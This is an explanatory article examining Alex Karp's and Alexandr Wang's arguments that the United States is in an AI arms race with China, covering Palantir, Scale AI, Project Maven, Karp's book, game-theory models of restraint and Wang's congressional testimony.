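# Alex Karp and Alexandr Wang on the AI arms race with China

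## Who Karp and Wang are and what their companies sell

Alex Karp and Alexandr Wang are American technology executives who argue that the United States is in an AI arms race with China and that Silicon Valley must work with the Pentagon to win it. Karp is chief executive of Palantir Technologies, which sells armed forces, intelligence agencies and businesses software for combining and analysing data. Wang co-founded Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, and ran it until he left for Meta in June 2025. Both companies were selling to the Pentagon while Karp and Wang urged it to adopt more AI.

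Karp and Wang describe AI development as a race between countries that one side wins and the other loses. People do not talk about most technologies this way. When a second country learned to make refrigerators, the first did not lose anything. The race framing fits weapons better, because a weapon's value depends on what the other side has.

Both men link the AI race to deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. In his New York Times essay *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp (2023) took the idea from the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that "the power to hurt is bargaining power." On this view, a country that builds a weapon and convinces its rivals that it would use it seldom has to. But a country can deter an opponent that has more weapons if it can still do more damage than the opponent would accept. Deterrence is therefore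 a reason to have military AI, but not necessarily a reason to have it first.

### Palantir

Karp, the investor Peter Thiel and several others founded Palantir in 2003. In-Q-Tel, the venture fund the CIA set up, was an early investor. Armies and spy agencies keep records in many systems that different suppliers built at different times. Palantir's software combines these records, links entries about the same person, place or object, and lets analysts search them all at once.

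*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, describes the use of Palantir's software in Afghanistan. A few months after the September 11, 2001, attacks, the Marine officer Drew Cukor was working there with lists of al-Qaeda names in Excel and diagrams of their connections in PowerPoint, which helped little. In 2011 he helped bring in Palantir's software, which had 250 users within eight weeks. It combined fingerprints, weather patterns and other information that might be relevant to the Taliban's homemade bombs. Analysts could see from the combined records that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

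Palantir can do this work without building the most advanced AI models, because it connects other companies' models to its customers' data. The first such model on the Pentagon's classified networks was Anthropic's Claude, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Karp therefore gains when the armed forces adopt AI, whichever American lab has the best model.

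### Scale AI

Wang founded Scale in 2016 with Lucy Guo, a product designer. He was 19 and had spent a year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *Inside the rise of Alexandr Wang and Meta's $14 billion bet* (Goldman and Garfinkle, 2025), the two first planned software for a doctors' concierge service, then spent most of a summer working out what to build instead. Guo left the company in 2018.

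Wang explained their eventual choice at a think-tank event in May 2025, transcribed in CSIS's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). He described three inputs to AI. Compute is processing power and the chips, data centres and electricity that provide it. Algorithms are the methods that use this power. Data is the material the model learns from. Wang said that in 2016 OpenAI and DeepMind were working on algorithms and Nvidia on compute, but few companies were working on data.

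Scale's original business was data labelling. It paid people to annotate or write the examples from which AI models learn. Its first customers made self-driving cars. Workers marked which shapes in a car's camera images were pedestrians and which were plastic bags, and with enough examples the car's software learned to tell them apart. From 2019 Scale also worked with OpenAI on language models, including early experiments that used people's judgements of a model's answers to train it towards the ones they preferred. Scale recruited gig workers for this labour through two subsidiaries, Remotasks and Outlier, RTÉ reported. A lawyer whose firm was suing Scale over its labour practices put the number of these workers at roughly 60,000.

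Scale began making military products later. It worked with Meta and the Defense Department to make Defense Llama, a military version of Meta's Llama 3 model. It built a planning system out of AI agents for Thunderforge, a project with the Pentagon's innovation unit and its Indo-Pacific command. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks over many steps instead of only answering questions. Scale also designed methods for testing whether an AI system is reliable enough for military use. But data was still its biggest source of money in June 2025, according to Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*.

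### Project Maven

Karp and Wang both define themselves against what happened at Google in 2018. The Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the project that April after seeing a demonstration of a model that a start-up had trained on unclassified drone footage for $120,000. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The Intercept (2018) reported that the Pentagon wanted companies to build on this, so that software could sift the images from its 1,100 drones and help analysts direct bombing strikes against the Islamic State.

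Google won a contract that September and tried to keep it quiet by working through another contractor, ECS Federal. The news came out in March 2018. More than 4,600 employees signed a petition against the deal and at least 13 resigned, according to a Reuters count carried by Firstpost. They objected that the work clashed with Google's stated principle of doing no harm, and that using such a new technology in lethal situations was risky. Staff wrote in an open letter that "Google should not be in the business of war." Executives defended the contract at first, but on June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would let it lapse in March 2019.

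Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Maven for the Pentagon, later argued that the Pentagon lost control of the story because the two sides had not said openly what they were trying to do, FedScoop reported. That may explain some of the anger, but employees who wanted no part in war would hardly have changed their minds after learning more about the targeting.

Google and Palantir did different work on Project Maven. Google supplied algorithms that recognise objects in video. The Maven team kept using them after March 2019, with another company maintaining them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended its part. Palantir built the platform on which officers see the map, the video and the algorithms' detections together, and it had started on a prototype in 2018, while Google was still under contract. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) gives the usual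 account, that Palantir filled the gap Google left, which is roughly right about who gained but rather wrong about the work. In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson doubts that anyone simply took over from Google, because Amazon and Microsoft had roles in Maven too. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System, now Maven's main product. One member of the project told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life" when its Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down.

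Karp's 2023 essay describes the contract that Google gave up as work on "a critical system for planning and executing special forces operations." That is a better description of what Maven later became than of what it was when Google's staff rebelled. Special operators in Somalia received the software at the end of 2017, found it useless and disconnected it. Even after a contractor helped them get some use out of it, more than half of the detections were wrong, according to Kraus. But by 2026, American forces had used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to CSIS.

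Maven also shows why dollar figures in this field need careful reading. Google's executives spoke of a contract worth only $9 million, while the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Palantir's Maven contract is usually put at more than $1 billion, but that is its ceiling, the most the government may spend under it. Agencies commit money in portions and pay as the supplier delivers, and they may never reach the ceiling, so Palantir may have earned far less.

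After the protest, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the pledge in February 2025. In spring 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but this time management did not give way (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk." The reluctance Karp and Wang complain of was real in 2018, but by 2026 it was the exception among leading American AI companies.

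### How Wang came to military work

Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the US government developed the first atomic bombs at the Manhattan Project's secret laboratory. His parents were physicists at the national laboratory that grew out of it. He has said that nearly every adult he knew as a child was a scientist who had promised to use their skills for the country's security.

In 2018 Wang visited AI companies in China on a trip that one of Scale's investors had arranged. He told the audience at CSIS that every one of them was working on facial recognition and surveillance, "and they were very good." He concluded that AI's importance to national security would soon be impossible to overlook, and that the United States would need its best people and companies working on the problem. He decided that Scale would work for the military.

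Gregory Allen, who interviewed Wang at the event, had called Google's exit from Maven a mistake. He recalled that people in the industry at the time expected the Pentagon to be a terrible customer. They thought a start-up that worked for it would lose money and that its best engineers would quit. Wang confirmed that Scale's investors and employees were sceptical and that some employees left over the decision to work for the Pentagon. He called the work a "moral imperative."

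Wang gave this account seven years later, to a sympathetic audience. The departures make it more believable, because Scale accepted them before military AI was fashionable. The trip is weaker evidence, because visitors on an investor's tour see the companies the investor picked, and software for watching a population is quite different from a weapon. What Wang saw supports the claim that Chinese firms were capable and willing to serve the state. It is less useful for judging whether China was ahead in military AI or how its army meant to use it.

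### Public statements and the move to Meta

The two men's main public statements on the race run from 2023 to 2026:

- **July 2023.** Karp's newspaper essay on AI weapons appears on July 25, with the line "This is an arms race of a different kind, and it has begun." A week earlier Wang tells a House Armed Services subcommittee that "AI is China's Apollo project" and that China outspends the United States on AI tools three to one, as Time reported.
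- **January 2025.** Wang addresses a letter to President Trump in a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post, saying that America must win the AI war.
- **February 2025.** Karp publishes *The Technological Republic*, written with the Palantir executive Nicholas Zamiska, on what Silicon Valley owes the state.
- **April 2025.** Wang testifies to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asking among other things for a national reserve of AI data. "You're becoming a regular up here," one congressman tells him, in The Japan Times' report.
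- **April 2026.** Palantir posts a 22-point summary of Karp's book on X. The post draws 32 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026).
- **September 2026.** Karp says that "being left behind is probably the biggest danger now," on a stage with the US commerce secretary. IANS's *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026) has the remarks.
- **November 2026.** Wang writes on X that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity could hardly keep control of AI systems that improve themselves without limits.

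When he wrote the November post, Wang had been at Meta for more than a year. Meta's newest model, Llama 4, had disappointed in April 2025, and the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called Wang for advice. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes their conversation, which lasted about 44 minutes, and the long memo Wang sent two days later on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. Zuckerberg first proposed that Wang join Meta. Wang resisted, saying that any deal would have to give Scale's investors an immediate return, and in May they discussed a $5 billion investment by Meta in Scale. By June they had agreed on $14.3 billion for 49% of the company in non-voting shares, and Wang's own stake was reportedly worth $5 billion. Meta also agreed to buy at least $500 million of Scale's data a year for five years, according to a source cited by Goldman and Garfinkle. Wang stayed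 on as Scale's chairman. Scale had always presented itself as neutral among the AI laboratories, and after the deal Google and OpenAI were reportedly planning to stop using it.

Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer and head of its Superintelligence Labs. Superintelligence is the industry's term for AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. When he appealed to Trump and Congress in 2025, he headed a company that sold data and military software. He gave his November 2026 warning as a Meta executive. Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion that year, most of it for AI, according to *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

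## Karp's case that Silicon Valley owes the state AI weapons

Karp's book with Zamiska is about who should build the weapons for the AI arms race. Karp and Zamiska, in *The Technological Republic*, argue in six steps:

1. The American state and its military made Silicon Valley possible.
2. The technology industry then turned away from the state and put its talent into consumer apps.
3. Deterrence is passing from atomic weapons to AI, so America's safety will depend on its military software.
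4. America's adversaries will build AI weapons whatever America does.
5. Silicon Valley's engineers therefore have an "affirmative obligation" to take part in defending the nation.
6. The Pentagon must learn to buy drone swarms and software, through a new Manhattan Project that joins the government and the technology industry.

Karp argues that engineers should build weapons for two independent reasons: they owe the country something, and the country is in danger.

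### What engineers owe

The authors have good evidence that the military helped build Silicon Valley. For a time after the Second World War, factories in Santa Clara County produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. Fairchild, whose semiconductor division in Mountain View made the first primitive personal computers possible, built equipment for the CIA's spy satellites from the late 1950s. Lockheed, Westinghouse and other contractors had thousands of people working on weapons in the valley into the 1990s. The Air Force supported the psychologist Joseph Licklider's research for a 1960 paper on how people and computers could work together. The Pentagon agency that hired him in 1962 later developed precursors of the internet and GPS.

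Their account of what happened next is weaker. Karp and Zamiska complain that a generation of founders raised enormous sums to build photo-sharing apps and "chat interfaces." They blame an elite that had drifted from the rest of the country, and programmers who had never lived through a war. But consumers paid for much of the technology that Karp and Zamiska want the military to have. Nvidia made graphics chips for video games long before anyone trained language models on them, and the companies behind the chat interfaces now supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

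In an excerpt for The Free Press, an online newspaper, Karp and Zamiska give examples of the industry's reluctance besides Google's retreat from Project Maven. OpenAI prohibited military uses of its AI in 2022, and protesters gathered outside its office after it changed course in early 2024. Microsoft's employees objected in 2019 to making headsets for soldiers, but the company went ahead. Both companies ended up open to military work despite the objections.

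Even if the history is right, public money spent in the 1950s does not obviously oblige an engineer today to build weapons. The Navy paid for missiles and received them, so normally nothing more would be owed. The internet is a better example, because its users received far more than they paid for. But those users include dentists and farmers, and nobody thinks they are obliged to help build weapons.

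Silicon Valley could also repay a debt to the public without building weapons. Karp and Zamiska quote a letter that President Roosevelt sent in November 1944 to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. Roosevelt wanted the partnership between science and the state to continue in peacetime, for public health and national welfare among other things. An engineer who read the letter could reasonably decide to work on vaccines. Karp and Zamiska also list medicine and education, alongside defence, as areas that Silicon Valley neglected.

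Karp and Zamiska have a better argument that does not depend on the 1950s. Engineers who refuse military work still enjoy the protection of the American armed forces, they write, but are "responsible for none of its costs." The principle that people who benefit from a shared effort should do their share of it is sound, but engineers do pay taxes, and it applies to everyone the armed forces protect. Karp seems to accept this. In Palantir's 2026 summary of the book, he and Zamiska suggest moving away from an all-volunteer military so that everyone shares the risk of war, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*. To show that programmers have a special duty, Karp must show that the country urgently needs something only they can make, so most of his case depends on the danger the country faces, not on what engineers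 owe it.

### Whether AI will replace the bomb

Karp and Zamiska credit American military power, including nuclear weapons, with preventing war between great powers since 1945. Now, they write, the atomic age is ending. Cheap swarms of drones will soon be able to find and kill an enemy, and aircraft carriers and fighter jets will become accessories to software. Yet the Pentagon requested only $1.8 billion for AI, or 0.2% of its $886 billion budget for 2024. The news report Karp and Zamiska link to gives a total of more than $3 billion when it includes a programme for connecting the armed services' sensors and weapons, which is still less than 0.5% of the budget.

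Software could decide battles and still be a poor replacement for nuclear weapons as a deterrent. A threat works only if the other side knows how much it would suffer. Everyone knows what a nuclear weapon does to a city, though nobody has used one in war since 1945. But an army cannot show how good its targeting software is without helping its rivals to copy or counter it, unless it uses the software in a war, as America did in Iran.

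The United States would also keep its nuclear weapons if it fell behind in drones, so it would hardly be "left utterly exposed," the outcome the authors fear. Their argument is more convincing for smaller conflicts. Few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a distant island, and a rival might well compare the two sides' drones before deciding whether to seize it.

RevDem's *America's Discontent with Democracy* (2025) summarises the aim of the new Manhattan Project as letting America and its allies develop the most advanced AI weapons and keep exclusive control of them. The original project is an awkward precedent. Its scientists thought they were racing Nazi Germany, but the work continued even after Allied investigators had found, by late 1944, that Germany was not close to building a bomb. America's exclusive control lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested a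 bomb it had built with the help of spies.

A reviewer for The American Conservative writes that the new project is arguably already under way. Stargate, a government-backed plan to expand America's AI infrastructure, would cost $500 billion, more than ten times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. But Stargate is a plan for data centres, so it doesn't share the Manhattan Project's purpose of building a weapon. A critic in The Nation (2025) objects that Karp treats the bomb as a source of national pride and ignores that it could end the world. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Wang and two co-authors warn that rivals might sabotage a new Manhattan Project.

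### If the rival builds anyway

Karp's most important claim is that America's adversaries will develop battlefield software "whether or not we do." A simple game shows how much depends on this claim. America and China each choose to build AI weapons or hold back. In each cell of the table, the first number is how good the result is for America and the second is how good it is for China. The numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

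| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **America builds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China builds, America gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back, so it should build. If China holds back, America gets 3 by holding back and 2 by building, so it should hold back too. China faces the same payoffs. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but each will build if it expects the other to.

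Suppose America thinks China will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 3p to America on average, and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is more than one half. Inspections help because they raise p. But the threshold depends on how bad it is for America to hold back while China builds. If that result were worth −6 instead of 0, America would need to be more than 87.5% sure that China would hold back.

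If being the only country with AI weapons is worth 4 instead of 2, each country does best by building them, whatever the other does, even though both would still prefer mutual restraint to an arms race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is then worthless unless someone can punish a country for breaking it.

Karp has described both games. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* (Mathews, 2026) reports that in March 2026 he said he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints on military AI if he knew that China, Russia and Iran would not build it. That fits the table, with p close to zero. But in 2025 he told CNBC that "either we win or China will win" (repeated in OODA Loop, *Palantir CEO Karp says AI is dangerous*). Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO says a surveillance state is preferable to China winning* reports his prediction that either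 America or China will be "the dominant player." If dominance is the prize, his view is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. The difference would matter a great deal if China ever offered to negotiate. A president who believed in the first game would want to find out whether the offer was sincere, while one who believed in the second would expect both sides to cheat.

Karp told Mathews it was "a fact" that the adversaries will build AI weapons, and he and Zamiska call it an "uncomfortable fact" in the excerpt, but they offer no evidence in either place. It is easy to believe that China is building AI weapons, since armies usually want cheap and effective weapons, but it is much harder to show that China would build them even if America agreed not to. China's behaviour today cannot settle that, because America is building them too.

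### Calls to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the whole industry to slow down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had agreed by that night. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier, and neither Washington nor Beijing, the players in Karp's game, took up the idea. The companies' agreement is itself weak evidence of restraint, because they released stronger models within weeks, as *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) complains.

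Amodei also shares Karp's worry about who builds AI first. In a second essay in November he rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes that line and disagrees with it in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. America would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a similar plan for a single company, which would stop training stronger models and resume if its rivals did not follow. He admits that companies are bad at acting on such ambiguous evidence.

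These plans would test China's intentions. With the numbers in the table, holding back for one round while China builds lowers America's payoff by 1. If China then follows, America's payoff rises by 2 in every later round. Over five later rounds, the test is worth making if the chance that China follows is better than one in ten. A supporter of Karp could answer that America might never make up the lost round. Lifland himself thinks a slowdown of "many years" is necessary and that America's lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he wants a deal with China and not just a pause.

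Someone would also have to check that the other side had stopped. Max Hodak, a brain-implant entrepreneur, said on a panel in November that a ban on AI training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). He may be exaggerating, because training the largest models takes huge data centres that are difficult to hide. Drone software would be much harder to inspect, since an army can copy it in minutes and store it anywhere.

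Karp therefore has a stronger case about weapons than about AI as a whole, but he reasons the same way about both. In March, gentic.news' *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning* (2026) quoted him as saying he would favour pausing the technology completely if America had no adversaries. Sina Finance's *Palantir CEO称暂停AI如同让对手获胜* (2026), whose title means that pausing AI is like letting opponents win, carried the remark on September 13, the day after Amodei's call. Karp had made it six months earlier, so he was not answering Amodei.

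### Reviews and the cost of purity

The 2026 paperback of Karp and Zamiska's book opens with praise the publisher selected. An Irish Times reviewer found the book "nuanced and provocative" and thought even ardent pacifists should consider its arguments. A Financial Times reviewer called it fascinating, "if at times disturbing." The New Yorker's critic found it more convincing on how Silicon Valley failed the nation than on how the nation failed Silicon Valley.

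Some reviewers liked the book's aim more than its execution. *Our Straussian Techocracy*, in Liberties, calls it "admirable" to want Silicon Valley's values closer to those of the country. In *The Technological Republic (Review)*, Robbins enjoys the book's wandering through history and notes that a work some 250 years older also held that commerce should serve the nation.

Dave Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, was much harsher. In *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, Karpf (2026) calls the book "an irredeemable mess" and, like several other critics, a sales pitch. He also asks which enemies and which values Karp means when he says engineers should defeat America's enemies and defend its values. A programmer might gladly help to deter an invasion but refuse to help with deportations. Palantir sells software for both kinds of work, and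 a programmer can't work out which to refuse from a general duty to defend the nation.

Karp and Zamiska expected people to dislike the mixing of business with national purpose, and they answer that "purity comes at a cost." This is a reasonable reply to an employee who wants to avoid personal complicity, because the Pentagon can usually find another supplier, which may be less careful. But it does not answer someone who thinks a particular weapon would make war more likely, since that person can accept that refusing to build it does some harm and still think that building it would do more.

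### Companies that set limits

The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon early in 2026 tested Karp's idea of duty in practice. Anthropic wanted safeguards against the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Karp told Mathews that he was "totally in favor" of limits on domestic agencies' use of AI, and that Silicon Valley should form a consortium to impose them on itself. But he wanted the Pentagon to have "wide license" because its enemies will use the same technology.

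That argument works better against Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons than against its limit on surveillance, because a need to match China's drones doesn't justify watching Americans. Karp said the Pentagon had no plans to use the products at home. If so, a clause forbidding domestic use would hardly have constrained the Pentagon. But Karp has also used the race to defend surveillance. In the remarks that Gizmodo reported, he acknowledged its "huge dangers" but added that "you will have far fewer rights if America's not in the lead."

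At a conference that March, Karp also made a threat of sorts, saying that the government would nationalise the technology of AI companies that take away white-collar jobs and then refuse to help the military. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*, points out that Palantir's own platform relied on Anthropic's Claude, so the quarrel threatened its product. Karp's prediction about how the government will use its power gives a company a reason to obey even if it owes the government nothing. The threat also fits poorly with the book, in which Karp and Zamiska say that people who build important technology have a responsibility to "expose and defend their views," as Amodei did when he published his objections.

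### From the 22 points to sovereign AI

Palantir's 22-point summary of the book in April 2026 repeated more bluntly the claim that adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates," and said the only open question about AI weapons is "who will build them and for what purpose." That assumes an answer to the question Lifland and Irving want to test. Karp and Zamiska also called for undoing the "postwar neutering of Germany and Japan," which would give China and Russia more armed rivals and perhaps more reason to build AI weapons.

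The reaction to the post was mostly about other things. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the claim that some cultures are "regressive and harmful" drew the most scrutiny. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, wrote, "If Evil could tweet, this is what it would!" The political scientist Cas Mudde called the post "Technofascism pure!" and urged Europe to divest from Palantir, according to DW's *Palantir* (2026). These critics may be right about the company's politics, but the post's unpleasantness does not weaken its argument about whether China would build AI weapons anyway.

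In an interview around the start of July, Karp attacked his own industry, criticizing OpenAI and Anthropic and calling the AI business "effing insane," as Moore (2026) softens the quote in *‘Something has gone completely wrong’*. Palantir then published nine points on "AI sovereignty," urging institutions to keep their data and own their model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* treats this as an attack on AI companies that charge customers by the amount of text their models process. Palantir's alternative uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a ban on such models would hurt the company.

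In November Karp told investors that this "Sovereign AI moment" was "purpose-built for Palantir," as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp bets on Sovereign AI* (2026) reported. He also said it was dividing every institution into haves and have-nots. Companies and government agencies, like countries, now had to fear falling behind.

In September he had called being left behind probably the biggest danger. But he also told CNBC in 2025 that his "general bias on AI is it is dangerous," and later that year that America must "absorb a lot of risk" in the race, according to Axios' *U.S. must "absorb a lot of risk" in AI race* (2025). In the table's terms, he thinks racing (1) is bad but better than being left behind (0). That ranking could be wrong if the race itself endangers both countries. If a second country racing made it so much more likely that someone loses control of an AI system that the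 result when both build was worth −1, America would do better to hold back even if China built. Such a risk is hard to believe for drones but more plausible for AI that helps to build its own successors, which Amodei gave as a reason for slowing down.

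## Wang's case that America must win an AI war

While Karp wants engineers to build weapons, Wang wants the American government to treat all of AI, from power stations to office records, as a contest with China. Between January and May 2025, Wang argued that AI will decide which country is stronger, that China had nearly closed the gap, and that Washington could still change the outcome if it spent more money and spent it differently.

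### The letter to Trump

Wang wrote to Trump on January 21, 2025, the day after the inauguration. The full text, which Scale AI posted online, is more careful about China than the advertisement's slogan. Wang wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 and that "this is no longer the case," which could still mean they were eleven months behind. He also warned that America risked "falling and staying behind," so he evidently thought it was still ahead.

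In the first of his five recommendations, Wang urged Washington to divide its AI investment more like leading technology companies do, and then to spend more than China on AI that is ready for use. He wrote that China's government outspends America's about ten to one on putting AI to use. Leading technology companies put roughly 60% of their AI investment into compute, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms, while the US government puts about 90% into algorithms, leaving about 10% for compute and data together.

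He gave no sources for these figures, and eighteen months earlier he had put the ratio at three to one. Both ratios could be right if they count different things, but a reader of the letter cannot tell whether they do. The comparison also leaves out private investment in AI, which Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put at about $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China in 2024. The Chinese state does much of what private investors do in America, so neither comparison is fair by itself.

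The companies' split is also a doubtful guide for a government. A company that trains models needs enormous amounts of compute, but a government can buy the finished model. A government has good reason to fund research into algorithms, since companies tend to spend too little on discoveries that their rivals can copy. Wang's complaint about the government's own data is stronger, because no company can put an agency's records in order without the agency's help.

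His other recommendations were less warlike. He wanted agencies to make their data ready for AI by 2027, a new energy council to draw up a plan within 100 days for the cheapest electricity in the world, and a task force to review regulations that hold back AI jobs. On safety, he wanted regulators to write rules for particular uses of AI, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop tests for the most advanced models. Most of this would be worth doing even if China had no AI industry, but the race adds a deadline and a reason to put these projects ahead of others.

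### Data, agents and a single standard

Wang (2025), in *Statement by Alexandr Wang*, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee on April 9 that China led on data, America led on compute, and the two were tied on algorithms. He called it "a neck-and-neck race" and said the country that won on data would almost certainly win overall.

Wang's evidence for China's lead on data mostly showed how much effort China was making. China was subsidising the work with vouchers and tax breaks, had announced seven bases for data annotation and, by Scale's own analysis, was spending "billions per year" on AI-ready data. He did not say how much Americans spent. If American companies really put 30% of their AI investment into data, as he had written in January, $109 billion of private investment would mean about $33 billion for data. This rough calculation makes China's lead hard to take for granted.

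Wang arranged his proposals under four pillars: Dominate, Unleash, Innovate and Promote. The first would create a National AI Data Reserve, a central store of government data that every agency's AI programmes could use. This would probably help agencies run better, but it is less clear that tax files and inspection reports would help an American company train better models than its Chinese rivals. A central store would also be an attractive target for China. In 2015 the government's personnel office disclosed that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had taken records on more than 21 million people.

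Under the second pillar, Congress would require every agency to start at least one major AI agent programme within a year. Agencies had listed more than 1,700 possible uses for AI, but Wang said none had made meaningful progress. Officials would oversee AI agents making many of the decisions that officials had made themselves. In his interview at CSIS three weeks later, Wang called fears about giving immature AI systems important jobs "very reasonable" and asked for thorough testing first. A one-year deadline discourages that testing, because an agency can meet it by launching something that isn't ready.

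The third pillar was a single federal standard for AI. State legislators had introduced more than 700 AI bills in 2024, with inconsistent definitions, and a company that had to satisfy all of them would have less time for its product. Wang compared AI to a laptop, which can be used for research or for hacking. The government punishes the hacking but does not restrict the laptop. But an AI agent, unlike a laptop, can carry out many steps without a person at the keyboard. Wang's request in January for tests of advanced models suggests that he did not want to rely only on rules about use.

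The last pillar was promoting American AI abroad. Wang said that "AI geopolitical swing states" would soon have to choose between Western and Chinese technology, and that America had already lost ground this way in 5G mobile networks. The language of war may not help persuade these countries, which may want good American software without wanting America to win a war. When a moderator asked an audience at Web Summit Qatar in February 2025 about the advertisement's slogan, most people disagreed with it, TechCrunch reported. Qatar's government was one of Scale's customers, and Wang praised it to Congress for adopting AI faster than America.

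### The figures on China

Some of the testimony's figures don't match the sources in its footnotes. Wang said that China's army had issued 81 contracts to language-model companies in the first half of 2024. The footnote cites a South China Morning Post article on AI adoption in China's public sector, which names Zhipu and iFlytek as the winners. The public sector includes many buyers besides the army, so the 81 contracts may well include civilian ones. At CSIS, Wang said the army had issued "over 81" contracts in the whole year.

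He also told the committee that China would spend at least $110 billion on chip manufacturing in 2025. He cites a Reuters article about a forecast by SEMI, an industry association, which expected the whole world to spend $110 billion on chipmaking equipment and China to spend $38 billion. He put a Bank of China investment at 1.4 trillion yuan, but the article he cites puts it at 1 trillion. These slips all make China's effort look bigger. The correct figures would still have given Congress reason to worry, since China was expected to spend more on chipmaking equipment than any other country.

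By May, Wang was describing the models of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba as "certainly on par with frontier U.S. models," although the two companies had much less compute. He concluded that compute alone would not decide the race. He also doubted that America's lead in compute was safe. Citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, he said that Huawei's new system had about twice the computing power of Nvidia's best and used five times the electricity. That is about two and a half times as much electricity per calculation, which China can supply because it builds power stations quickly.

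America had a small lead in late 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. Wang had named an earlier Kimi model in his testimony as a rival to America's best. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity, which matters more to armed forces than most benchmarks do. Both comparisons cover only publicly available models, and companies in either country may have better ones they haven't released.

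Wang was therefore right that the gap had fallen well below a year. His claim about data looks weaker. If China led on data in April 2025 and data nearly always decides the race, China should have pulled ahead by now. Perhaps China never led on data, or compute matters more than he told Congress.

### Winner takes all

A gap of three to seven months justifies an "AI war" only if a small lead can become a large one. Wang said at CSIS that this could happen because AI systems improve quickly and their improvements compound, so "there might be some winner-take-all sort of dynamic." The winner would gain economic and military strength.

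Compounding widens a country's percentage lead only if being ahead makes that country improve faster. Suppose America is three months ahead and AI in both countries gets 5% better every month. America's AI is then about 16% better than China's, and it will still be 16% better in ten years. If America instead improves by 6% a month, its advantage reaches about 45% after two years and more than 100% after five.

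Wang explains this with a feedback loop. An army or a company that uses AI widely collects data on where it fails, trains a better version and gets more use out of it. This is a good argument for using AI early, but a follower can narrow the gap by studying the leader's published methods and products and skipping its mistakes. DeepSeek and Alibaba caught up in this way or by their own ingenuity, and Chinese models have stayed within months of America's since. Their success, which Wang himself cites, is evidence against the idea that the leader wins the race for good.

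Wang was right to hedge the claim. The case for it would be much stronger if AI systems took over AI research, because the country with the best AI would then also have the best researchers.

### Threats of sabotage

In March 2025, between the letter and the testimony, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. They argue that if one country tried to build superintelligence before anyone else, its rivals would have every reason to sabotage the project before it was finished. If the project succeeded, that country could dominate them, and if the AI escaped control, they would suffer along with everyone else. Wang and his co-authors call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

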